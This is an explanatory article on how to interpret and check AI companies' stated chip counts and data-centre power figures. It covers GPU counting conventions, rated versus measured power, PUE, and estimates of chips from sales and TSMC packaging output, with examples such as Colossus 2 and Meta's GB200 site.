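# AI companies' own figures for computing power and electricity: how reliable they are and how to check them

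## What a megawatt or a chip count in a company statement measures

AI companies mainly describe the size of their computing operations by the number of chips or by the electrical power for the data centres that house them. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training and running an AI model. Companies state power in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). Both kinds of figure appear in press releases, investor presentations, permit applications and executives' social media posts. Neither means much on its own, because two companies can each announce "one gigawatt" and have sites of quite different size. In January 2026, people also disagreed over whether Colossus 2, a data centre of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had reached a gigawatt.

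Forecasters want these numbers because computing capacity ("compute") is an input to AI progress that they can project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithmic techniques and data as the key inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls compute growth easier to forecast, since the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a family of models that date the arrival of human-level AI by estimating when enough compute will exist. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link compute to progress most directly. They measure progress by the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They derive that if compute rather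 than research labour limits algorithmic progress, this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. When they use OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, the forecast arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks moves from 2029 to 2033. An error in the company's figure would directly affect a forecast of this kind.

### Who makes the outside estimates

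The two main outside estimators are Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that publishes a free database of AI data centres, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database puts its coverage at 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a wide 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The largest donor listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*, by far, is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 and $2.74 million in March for the data centre tracker. Epoch AI also does paid work, some of it for companies whose sites it measures. Its listed clients include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). It keeps part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks.

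Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020. It now sells a model of data centre capacity that covers more than 6,500 structures, a model of chip shipments, and consulting. According to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*, its customers are AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors. SemiAnalysis' *Core Research* describes the firm's newsletter as "the public layer" of research that it sells to subscribers "putting capital to work". The firm has recently moved closer to investing. A fund bearing its name, SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, filed a notice with the US securities regulator in July 2026, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). In September, SemiAnalysis bought the investment research firm Citrini, as 董静 reported in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, citing Bloomberg.

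Neither Epoch AI nor SemiAnalysis is wholly disinterested, but Epoch AI publishes its formulas and much of its code, so readers can check its work without having to trust its motives. Most of the data behind SemiAnalysis's estimates is available only to subscribers.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A building that draws a steady 100 megawatts for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours of energy. Companies nearly always state a site's size as power, but annual reports and electricity statistics often give energy, so a check frequently starts with a conversion. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* converts Seattle's annual use of about 9 million megawatt-hours to roughly one gigawatt by dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year.

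That gigawatt is the city's average demand, and demand on a cold evening will be higher. Epoch AI uses the figure to convey the size of Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, which means comparing the most a data centre can draw with what a city draws on average. The comparison is harmless as an illustration, but it would be a mistake to use it to test a company's claim. Average and peak power are related by the load factor, which is the average power drawn over a period divided by the peak power drawn in that period.

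Estimating a building's yearly energy use from its equipment requires an assumption about how heavily the equipment is used, so two analysts who agree on the number and type of chips can still reach different estimates. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) multiplies the number of AI chips by their average power, a utilisation factor and the hours in a year, then scales the result up for cooling and other overheads.

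### From the chip to the whole site

A hypothetical building with room for 1,000 server racks of 72 GPUs each could hold 72,000 GPUs. If each GPU has a rated power of 1.2 kilowatts, the GPUs alone come to 86 megawatts. Rated power, also called the nameplate figure, is the maximum in the maker's specification, not a measurement of what the chip draws at work.

But GPUs sit in servers, along with ordinary processors, memory and internal networking. Server power is the electricity that the AI servers draw at full load, including all these parts. For the invented building it is 132 megawatts, or 132 kilowatts a rack. (Real racks draw a similar amount. Epoch AI puts the processors in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times a common figure for racks in data centres that do no AI work.) IT power also includes storage machines and the switches that connect the racks, which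 bring the total to 150 megawatts here. Facility power, the most the whole site can draw, adds cooling, electrical losses and lighting, for a total of 210 megawatts.

A spokesperson could truthfully describe the building in this example as 86, 132, 150 or 210 megawatts. The example uses Epoch AI's standard ratios, which would change with a different design.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Peak PUE is facility power divided by IT power at maximum load, which is 1.4 for the invented building. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher than ordinary PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google averaged a PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google and other very large operators, and 1.4 for most others. Companies tend to advertise the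 ordinary PUE, and multiplying IT power by that figure underestimates the grid connection a site needs.

Even a chipmaker's specifications can be unclear about what a megawatt figure covers. Nvidia advertises 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs in a "100 MW AI factory" but does not specify whether the 100 megawatts are IT power or facility power. Each GPU accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of IT power if the figure is IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts if it is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.2.

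### What counts as one GPU

A chip count depends on which unit is counted, though it can look more reliable than a figure in megawatts. The smallest unit is the die, a single piece of silicon. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024, two dies and their memory make up a package, such as the B200, and the package is what most people mean by a GPU. A GB200 "superchip" joins two B200s to one ordinary processor. A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, and therefore 72 GPUs and 144 dies.

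If the company has so far filled 700 of the 1,000 racks in the invented building, its hardware can be counted as 700 racks, 25,200 superchips, 50,400 GPUs or 100,800 dies. The company could announce "50,000 GPUs" or "100,000 GPUs" for the same machines, depending on whether it counts each die as a GPU.

Nvidia has used both conventions. At its GTC event in March 2025, it began to count dies as GPUs. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) notes that the firm planned to name its next rack NVL144, although the rack would still hold 72 packages. The choice of unit greatly affects growth rates. At the same event, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the 1.3 million GPUs of the older Hopper generation that four large cloud companies bought in 2024 with their Blackwell purchases so far in 2025. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reported the Blackwell purchases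 as 1.8 million packages containing 3.6 million dies. Purchases had therefore risen by 38% if counted by package, but nearly tripled if counted by die.

In October 2025 Nvidia presented a total of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data treats this as three million chips, because small print on the slide explained that each chip counted as two GPUs. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) repeated the six million without that explanation. It also misreported four million Hopper GPUs as four billion, which at the stated revenue would mean $25 per GPU. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting each package as one GPU and restored the name NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Any Nvidia total from the ten months before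 that may therefore need halving to be comparable with earlier or later figures.

Buyers' statements can be unclear about which unit they count. Read literally, "50,000 GB200 NVL72" means 50,000 racks, or 3.6 million GPUs, which would need about 7.5 gigawatts of IT power at the invented building's ratios. That reading is easy to rule out, because no data centre in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking had much more than one gigawatt. If the writer meant superchips, the phrase describes 100,000 GPUs and some 210 megawatts. Epoch AI has found that such phrases usually mean 50,000 individual GPUs, or about 104 megawatts, and it checks each case against other sources. It is harder to choose between these last two readings, which differ by a factor of two, because both describe an ordinary site.

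The word "chips" is also ambiguous. Nvidia's specifications for the Rubin rack, which has 72 GPUs, list a total of 1,296 Nvidia and memory chips.

### H100-equivalents

Even an unambiguous count of packages doesn't determine how much computing a site can do, because chips differ enormously in speed. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would match a given set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. These are operations on numbers eight bits long, and Epoch AI chose that format because most of the largest training runs use it.

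An H100 can do 1.979 quadrillion such operations a second. A Rubin GPU can do 17.5 quadrillion, so it counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon, counts as 0.26 on Epoch AI's central estimate. So one "AI chip" can have 34 times the computing power of another. If each GPU in the invented building does 5 quadrillion operations a second, the 50,400 now in place count as about 127,000 H100-equivalents. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million.

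Nvidia often quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic. Patel and his co-authors complain that hardly anyone uses this mode, which doubles the quoted speed. Dividing one chip's sparse speed by another's ordinary speed makes a site look twice as large as it is. Even when calculated correctly, a figure in H100-equivalents gives only the chips' rated peak speed in one number format. Finished models often run in shorter formats, where the ratio between two chips' speeds may be different.

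Converting megawatts into H100-equivalents also requires knowing the chip generation. Nvidia's 100 megawatts of Rubin GPUs come to about 354,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as the hypothetical building gets from 105 megawatts of IT power.

### The stage a figure refers to

Real sites fill up over months or years, and a capacity figure can refer to any point along the way. Suppose the company in the example plans three identical buildings and has finished the first. It has a contract with the local utility for 120 megawatts and owns gas turbines with a nameplate capacity of 100 megawatts. Power from a company's own plant is called on-site generation, and it does not pass through the utility's meter.

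| Stage | What exists | Honest figure for the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A public plan | 630 MW facility power, three buildings |
| Contracted | A signed agreement for grid power | 120 MW from the utility |
| Under construction | Building and cooling equipment | 210 MW facility power, first building |
| Supplied with power | A live grid connection and working turbines | 220 MW of supply |
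| Chips installed | 700 racks in place | 105 MW IT power, 147 MW facility power |
| Running | Servers at work | 125 MW peak draw, 45 MW of it from turbines |
| Metered | The utility's record | 80 MW peak, 64 MW average |

The announced figure is nearly ten times the average draw at the meter, and it is the least certain because plans change. The developer Crusoe, for example, cut its plan for the Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. At sites already operating, the gap between current and planned power is smaller but still large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts of current IT power and 1,925 when complete. "Current" means what the site can draw today, and Epoch AI warns that actual draw may be lower.

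Suppose the company says only that it has "a 210-megawatt site", and a reporter obtains utility records that show a peak of 80 megawatts. The records can't show whether the company exaggerated, because almost any meter reading would be compatible with its claim. The 210 megawatts may be the capacity of the finished building, some racks may still be on order, and the turbines bypass the meter.

A statement that 700 racks were running on a given date, with 105 megawatts of IT power, can be checked against electricity use. Those racks imply up to 147 megawatts of facility power. A combined peak of 125 megawatts from the meter and the turbines would fit if the servers ran somewhat below full load, but a peak of 40 or 200 would be hard to explain. Figures for the same quantity can still vary. Epoch AI found six sources for the facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene, and they ranged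 from 139 to 190 megawatts.

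## Converting a number of chips into megawatts

When an AI company states how many chips it has installed and of what type, readers can work out how much power they need, because every server has a rated maximum power draw. Epoch AI converts chips to megawatts with a short formula. If a company publishes both figures, anyone can use the formula to check whether they are consistent. If it publishes only megawatts, an analyst can run the formula backwards to estimate the number of chips, but has to know or guess their type.

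### The formula and its constants

Epoch AI calculates IT power and facility power in two steps:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The number of chips comes from company statements or from data on sales and production. Server power per chip is the rated power of a whole server divided by the number of GPUs in it, so it includes each GPU's share of the power for processors, memory and fans. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) gives a rating of 10.2 kilowatts for Nvidia's standard H100 server, which holds eight GPUs. That makes 1.28 kilowatts per GPU, compared with a rating of 0.7 kilowatts for the H100 alone.

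The factor of 1.14 accounts for the power used by storage machines and the switches between racks. Epoch AI chose it after consulting experts and looking at Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72 rack, and uses the same value for every type of chip. Real sites differ from the reference design. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta's engineers, describes a site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs in unusual detail. It puts the network between the racks at 11% of the power of the GPU racks and supporting machines such as storage at another 10%, which implies a factor of about 1.21. Meta gave each GPU twice the network bandwidth of Nvidia's design, so its factor is probably on the high side.

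Epoch AI uses default peak PUEs of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has evidence about a particular site. The 1.4 is based on two published averages. The Uptime Institute reports a PUE of 1.44 for data centres of 30 megawatts or more, and SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* uses 1.35 for a typical data centre that rents out space. Both are ordinary PUEs, so 1.4 may be slightly low for a peak PUE. Meta's site provides some support for the 1.2. Each main switchboard there can carry about 3 megawatts, and Meta used to plan on 2.5 megawatts of IT equipment per switchboard, a ratio of 1.2. For the GB200 cluster it planned on 2.7 megawatts, a ratio of 1.11, and in summer the cooling equipment briefly needed more power than Meta had allowed for it.

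When Epoch AI knows only the rating of the chip itself, as with many non-Nvidia chips, it multiplies that rating by 1.74 to get IT power. The 1.74 is the 1.14 factor multiplied by about 1.53, the ratio of server power to chip power in a GB200 rack.

The shortcut wrongly assumes that every server is built like a GB200 rack. In older designs, everything around the chip uses more power relative to the chip itself. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), its page on SpaceXAI's first large data centre, gives 139 megawatts of IT power for 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kilowatts each, almost exactly twice the chip's own rating. If a Google or Amazon server resembles the H100 server more than the GB200 rack, multiplying by 1.74 will underestimate its power by about 13%.

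### Power per GPU in SpaceX's prospectus

Companies seldom publish chips and megawatts for the same cluster. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, did so for three of them when it prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives these figures for "compute power":

- about 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.30 kilowatts per GPU, at Colossus 1
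- about 110,000 GB200s at about 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts per GPU, at Colossus 2
- 110,000 GB300s (a later Blackwell model) at 220 megawatts, or 2.00 kilowatts per GPU, also at Colossus 2

Dividing the power by the number of chips also shows that SpaceX's 110,000 GB200s are individual GPUs rather than superchips, which contain two GPUs each. If they were superchips, the second cluster would have 220,000 GPUs and only 0.95 kilowatts for each. But each GPU in a GB200 is rated at 1.2 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server.

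The term "compute power" is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) infers that it means server power, but SpaceX's wording is ambiguous. The prospectus defines a related metric, "Nameplate Compute Draw", as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by their "all-in power draw". This leaves out cooling, distribution losses and lighting, so it can't be facility power. But "all-in" may or may not include a share of the power used by switches and storage, which counts toward IT power but not server power.

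One way to choose between the two readings is to compare SpaceX's figures with the manufacturers' ratings. For the H100, the ratings give 1.28 kilowatts of server power or 1.45 of IT power, and SpaceX's 1.30 clearly fits server power. The GB200 is less clear because published ratings for the rack vary. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives a range of 120 to 140 kilowatts. At 132 kilowatts a rack, each GPU's share is 1.83 kilowatts of server power or 2.09 of IT power, and SpaceX's 1.91 is nearer to server power. At 120 kilowatts, IT power would be 1.90, almost exactly SpaceX's figure. For the GB300, the 135-kilowatt rack rating in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) gives 1.88 kilowatts of server power or 2.14 of IT power, and SpaceX's 2.00 is about halfway between, so it doesn't favor either reading.

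SpaceX presumably used the term in the same sense throughout. If so, the H100 cluster makes Epoch AI's reading the more likely one. But Epoch AI has not applied that reading everywhere. If the 130 megawatts at Colossus 1 were server power, the cluster's IT power would be 148 megawatts, but Epoch AI lists it as 139.

If "compute power" means server power, multiplying the GB200 cluster's 210 megawatts by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI lists this figure for the site from October 2025 and still on January 13, 2026, around the time of the dispute over whether the site had reached a gigawatt. Facility power is then 287 megawatts with a peak PUE of 1.2, or 335 megawatts with a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI uses 1.4 by default for companies other than the big cloud providers. The cooling at Colossus 2 also supports the higher PUE, because the site relies on air-cooled equipment, which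 tends to need more power than evaporative cooling. If "compute power" already means IT power, facility power would be 252 to 294 megawatts.

Epoch AI's later figures for Colossus 2 come from the same multiplication. The first two clusters add up to 430 megawatts, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 490 megawatts of IT power in April 2026. SpaceX expected the next phase to add "at least 220,000" GB300s and "over 400" megawatts. Epoch AI's figure for June 2026 is 946 megawatts, which is 430 plus 400, multiplied by 1.14. That figure is more precise than "over 400" can support. If each new GPU needed 2.0 kilowatts, as in the earlier GB300 cluster, 220,000 of them would need 440 megawatts and the site total would be 992. Epoch AI did check its total against the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines, which suggested about 850 and 900 megawatts of IT power, but the 946 is still based on a company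 projection.

### From megawatts back to chips

An analyst can estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the IT power each GPU needs. The table does this for 100 megawatts. The first three rows use SpaceX's figures, treated here as server power, and Epoch AI's factor of 1.14. The last row uses an estimate of 220 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, because *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* found no published rating.

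| GPU | Server power per GPU | IT power per GPU | GPUs in 100 MW of IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.30 kW | 1.48 kW | 67,000 | 67,000 |
| GB200 | 1.91 kW | 2.18 kW | 46,000 | 116,000 |
| GB300 | 2.00 kW | 2.28 kW | 44,000 | 111,000 |
| Rubin | 3.06 kW | 3.48 kW | 29,000 | 254,000 |

A wrong guess about the chip skews the GPU count and the computing capacity in opposite directions. Someone who assumes H100s in a building full of GB200s will overestimate the number of GPUs by 47% and underestimate the computing capacity by 42%. Confusing the GB200 with the GB300 makes little difference, because they use similar power per GPU and Epoch AI lists the same 8-bit speed for both. Confusing chips from different generations causes larger errors, because a site of Rubin GPUs has nearly four times the capacity of a site of H100s with the same power.

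When a company doesn't name the chips at a site, Epoch AI infers them from what the company had bought by the time the site was operating, assuming that chips go into service a quarter after they are sold. It assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google site operating in the first quarter of 2026 uses a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips. The method is sensible on average, but it is a poor guide to any one building, since a company can put old chips in a new building.

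Sites that mix chip generations can also cause errors. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 holds 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (an H100 with more memory) and 30,000 B200s, with 340 megawatts of IT power and a capacity of 276,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who knew only the 340 megawatts, and assumed that a leading company would have filled the site with GB200s, would estimate 156,000 GPUs and 395,000 H100-equivalents, overstating the capacity by 43%. Anthropic, which rents the whole site, announced more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, low enough to show that most of them are older chips. An analyst with both a chip count and a power figure can therefore infer the generation even if the company doesn't name it.

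The Rubin row is the least certain. It implies 29,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts, but Nvidia advertises 40,000. Power management may explain the gap. Nvidia projects that software that adjusts each GPU's power, together with better site planning, can fit up to 40% more Rubin GPUs into the same power budget, and a 40% increase would bring 29,000 to about 40,000. The match may be a coincidence, since Nvidia's 100 megawatts may not be IT power. But if Nvidia did assume power management in its advertised number, the usual constants will give too low a chip count for Rubin sites whose operators use it.

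This already happens with the current generation at Meta's GB200 site. The site has 60 main switchboards. At Meta's old planning figure of 2.5 megawatts per switchboard, the total is 150 megawatts, which is the number Meta uses to describe the site. At the newer figure of 2.7 megawatts, the total is 162. Epoch AI's constants put the IT power of a GB200 at 2.09 kilowatts (1.2 multiplied by 1.74). Dividing the totals by that figure gives 72,000 GPUs for the lower one and 78,000 for the higher, but the site has about 83,000.

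The reason is that Meta does not let the GPUs draw their rated 1,200 watts. It planned the site with a limit of 960 watts per GPU and later raised this to 1,020. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that at the full 1,200 watts the site would have had room for 74,000 GPUs, which is close to what the formula gives. The limit makes economic sense for a company that is short of power. In Meta's simulations, lowering it from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced each GPU's performance by 5% and its power use by 17%, which made room for enough extra GPUs to raise the whole site's output by 9%. Other companies have the same incentive, so the error at Meta's site probably occurs at other sites too.

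### What chips draw when they work

The formula rests on rated power. Several groups have measured what AI hardware draws in practice.

Latif and colleagues measured the power drawn by one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They trained an image classifier and a language model that answers questions about images, and ran a stress test meant to load every GPU and processor fully. A single server may not be typical, because GPUs in a large cluster also spend time waiting for data from one another. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brookhaven data with public records from a cloud company that had linked up to 64 such servers.

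In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured power use during inference, meaning the use of a finished model, by sending streams of requests to a language model on a four-GPU H100 server. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured the newer B200 and B300, but only the boards that carry the GPUs, not the rest of the server. Meta's engineers measured whole racks of 36 GB200s while they trained a model.

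| Hardware and workload | Measured | Rated | Share of rating | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, training a language model | 7.92 kW (median) | 10.2 kW | 78% | Latif and colleagues |
| H100 server, stress test | 8.48 kW (highest) | 10.2 kW | 83% | Latif and colleagues |
| H100 server, image classifier in small batches | 4.68 kW (median) | 10.2 kW | 46% | Latif and colleagues |
| 64 H100 servers, training GPT-3 | 7.67 kW each (average) | 10.2 kW | 75% | Newkirk and colleagues |
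| Four-GPU H100 server, busy with inference | about 2.9 kW | 3.52 kW | 82% | Vercellino and colleagues |
| B200 board, training an image transformer | 0.93 kW | 1.0 kW | 93% | Zand and colleagues |
| B300 board, same training | 1.01 kW | 1.1 kW | 92% | Zand and colleagues |
| B300 board, running an image classifier | 0.40 kW | 1.1 kW | 36% | Zand and colleagues |
| GB200 rack with 36 GPUs, limited to 1,020 W each | about 49 kW | 72 kW | 68% | Ardestani and colleagues |

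GPU boards come much closer to their rated power than whole servers do. Transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, keep a GPU busy with a few large calculations, so it draws nearly as much power as it can. The other parts of the server stay further below their ratings. In the Brookhaven server, the eight GPUs account for 5.6 of the rated 10.2 kilowatts, which leaves 4.6 for processors, memory, network cards and fans. If the GPUs drew their full 5.6 kilowatts in the stress test, everything else drew only 2.9. Meta allows for this effect by rating each part of the rack below its maximum. It then takes about another 10% off the total because it expects the parts will hardly ever peak together.

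The H100 results agree well across laboratories and cluster sizes. No training run in the combined data averaged more than 76% of the rating, and the highest momentary reading was 8.76 kilowatts, or 86%. The evidence on GB200 racks is more limited, since it comes only from Meta, which uses its own rack design. The 49 kilowatts is the 70th percentile of the readings, which Meta chose because the sensors in its racks read too high. Part of the gap also exists because Meta limited the GPUs. For GB200s that run without a limit, 75% to 85% of the rating is a reasonable guess by analogy with the H100.

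A whole site draws even less of its rated power, because some servers are always idle or waiting. Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a 10-megawatt site that trains and adjusts models and a 1-megawatt site for inference, with cooling excluded from both sizes. Even with every server occupied, the training site never drew more than 73% of its rated power, and the inference site never drew more than 80%. With servers occupied 60% of the time, the sites averaged 47% and 53%, respectively.

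### Which figure suits which claim

Rated power is the better basis for a claim about capacity. It depends only on the installed hardware, so it does not change with the workload, and two sites with the same hardware have the same figure. SpaceX also reports rated power, defining its nameplate metric as installed capacity, which it says "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". But rated power can exceed what the building can supply, as Meta's site shows, so it is best treated as an upper limit.

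Rated power is misleading for checking a claim about electricity, such as a bill, a carbon footprint or a utility's meter reading. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates of training energy based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%. Their GPT-3 run used 465 kilowatt-hours over 57 minutes on 64 servers, but multiplying the servers' rated power by the run time gives 620 kilowatt-hours. A model fitted to the measurements cut the typical error to about 11%.

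Comparing rated power with measured power can lead to a wrong estimate of how many GPUs are running. The first GB200 cluster at Colossus 2 has a rated server power of 210 megawatts, but if its servers behave like the one at Brookhaven, they draw about 163 megawatts while training a language model. A reporter who measured 163 megawatts and assumed the servers were drawing their rated power would wrongly conclude that about a fifth of the GPUs were missing or switched off.

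Peak readings on a meter can also mislead, because operators now smooth their load. When Nvidia fitted a GB200 rack with power supplies that store energy, the rack's peak demand on the grid during training fell by 30%. Meta fills in the dips instead. When its GPUs pause to exchange data, they run dummy calculations that can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. A low peak therefore doesn't rule out a full set of chips, and a steady high draw may include power that does no useful work.

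### An error budget

The first GB200 cluster at Colossus 2 is a fairly good example because the company has stated both the number and the type of chips. The table uses what the company stated and varies the other factors within the ranges above.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power per GPU | 1.67 kW | 1.91 kW | 1.94 kW |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Peak PUE | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
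| IT power of 110,000 GPUs | 209 MW | 239 MW | 259 MW |
| Facility power | 251 MW | 311 MW | 362 MW |

The low and high columns assume that every factor is off in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, facility power is probably between about 265 and 340 megawatts, or 15% below to 10% above the central figure. Most of the uncertainty on the low side comes from the rack's rating, and most of it on the high side from the PUE.

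Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That figure covers its whole database, including the many sites where it has to estimate power from cooling equipment. It considers estimates from a known number of chips more trustworthy, which is consistent with the narrower range here.

Misidentifying the chips can easily cause a larger error than all of these. Mistaking H100s for GB200s changes the computing capacity by a factor of 1.7, and mistaking superchips for GPUs changes the count by a factor of two. Actual draw is also 15% to 30% lower than rated draw, and because the difference is always in the same direction, it doesn't average out over many sites. A forecaster who predicts electricity demand by adding up the rated power of every AI data centre will therefore overestimate it, however carefully each site was counted.

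## Counting chips from sales and production

Most data centre owners do not publish how many chips they have, but Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that packages most advanced AI chips, discusses its capacity with investors. Outsiders can use either source to estimate how many AI chips exist worldwide. That total is an upper limit on the number of chips that AI companies can truthfully claim to run between them.

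### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the revenue from computing hardware, splits it among chip models using what executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia sold about $11 billion of Blackwell hardware. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, which gives 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs.

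The price is the weakest input. Reported prices for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some buyers got discounts and some prices include a share of the server's cost.

Nvidia's revenue can be used to check the totals it gave in October 2025, which were four million Hopper GPUs and six million Blackwells, both excluding China. The revenue confirms that the six million counts each package twice. All of Nvidia's computing hardware brought in $111 billion from February to October 2025, and Blackwell sales were $11 billion in the quarter before, so total Blackwell sales by then can't have been much more than $122 billion. Six million packages would have sold for at most about $20,000 each, less than the $25,000 that Nvidia received on average for the older Hoppers. Three million packages would have sold for up to $41,000 each, which fits the reported prices.

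When Blackwells are counted by package, Epoch AI's model is fairly close to Nvidia's figures. It estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 8% more than Nvidia's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% fewer. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of GPUs, but the model's total for computing capacity is about 7% low, because a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the capacity of a Hopper.

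The evidence for the other makers is thinner:

- Google buys its chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's revenue, then works out a price from the cost of the parts and a profit margin of about 60%. Its median price for the newest chip in the model, the TPU v7, is $12,000. One research firm says $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.
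- Huawei's output is known only from analysts. For 2025 their figures run from 200,000 of its Ascend chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses 800,000.
- Cambricon is small but unusually open. Its annual report gives 117,436 units sold in 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes about 110,000 to its main AI chip.

Epoch AI's estimates for all the makers it covers add up to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. For most individual chips, the top of its 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The world total is probably more certain, because Epoch AI attributes over 60% of all computing capacity to Nvidia, the maker for which the evidence is best. The total leaves out smaller makers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's capacity, and it still includes chips that owners have retired.

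The total also goes out of date quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have become about 32 million by the middle of 2026. Broadcom shipped two million TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025. A current claim checked against last year's world total will therefore look far too large.

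### From chips to owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database attributes the chips to the companies that bought them, using makers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter.

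These shares are less certain than the world total. Epoch AI relies on analysts' public research and warns readers not to treat its work as a substitute for the analysts' paid research.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the same GPU can appear in both Microsoft's purchases and OpenAI's stated capacity. Adding the two companies' figures would count that GPU twice.

### Counting from the packaging line

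A second method starts with factory output. An AI chip needs its processor and its high-speed memory mounted close together, usually on a shared layer of silicon. TSMC does this with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which makes many of these layers at once on a round wafer 300 millimetres across. In *Artificial intelligence*, a paper in the energy journal *Joule*, De Vries-Gao (2025) estimated the number of chips from the number of wafers.

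Analysts estimated that TSMC could process about 126,500 CoWoS wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. They assigned 48% of the 2024 wafers, or about 158,000, to Nvidia. De Vries-Gao set aside 43,000 of these for Blackwell, which uses a newer version of the process, and left 115,000 for Hopper. Each wafer has room for 29 Hopper chips, so Nvidia could have made about 3.3 million that year. The calculation assumes that TSMC used its full capacity, which is reasonable for those two years because the company repeatedly told investors it could not meet demand.

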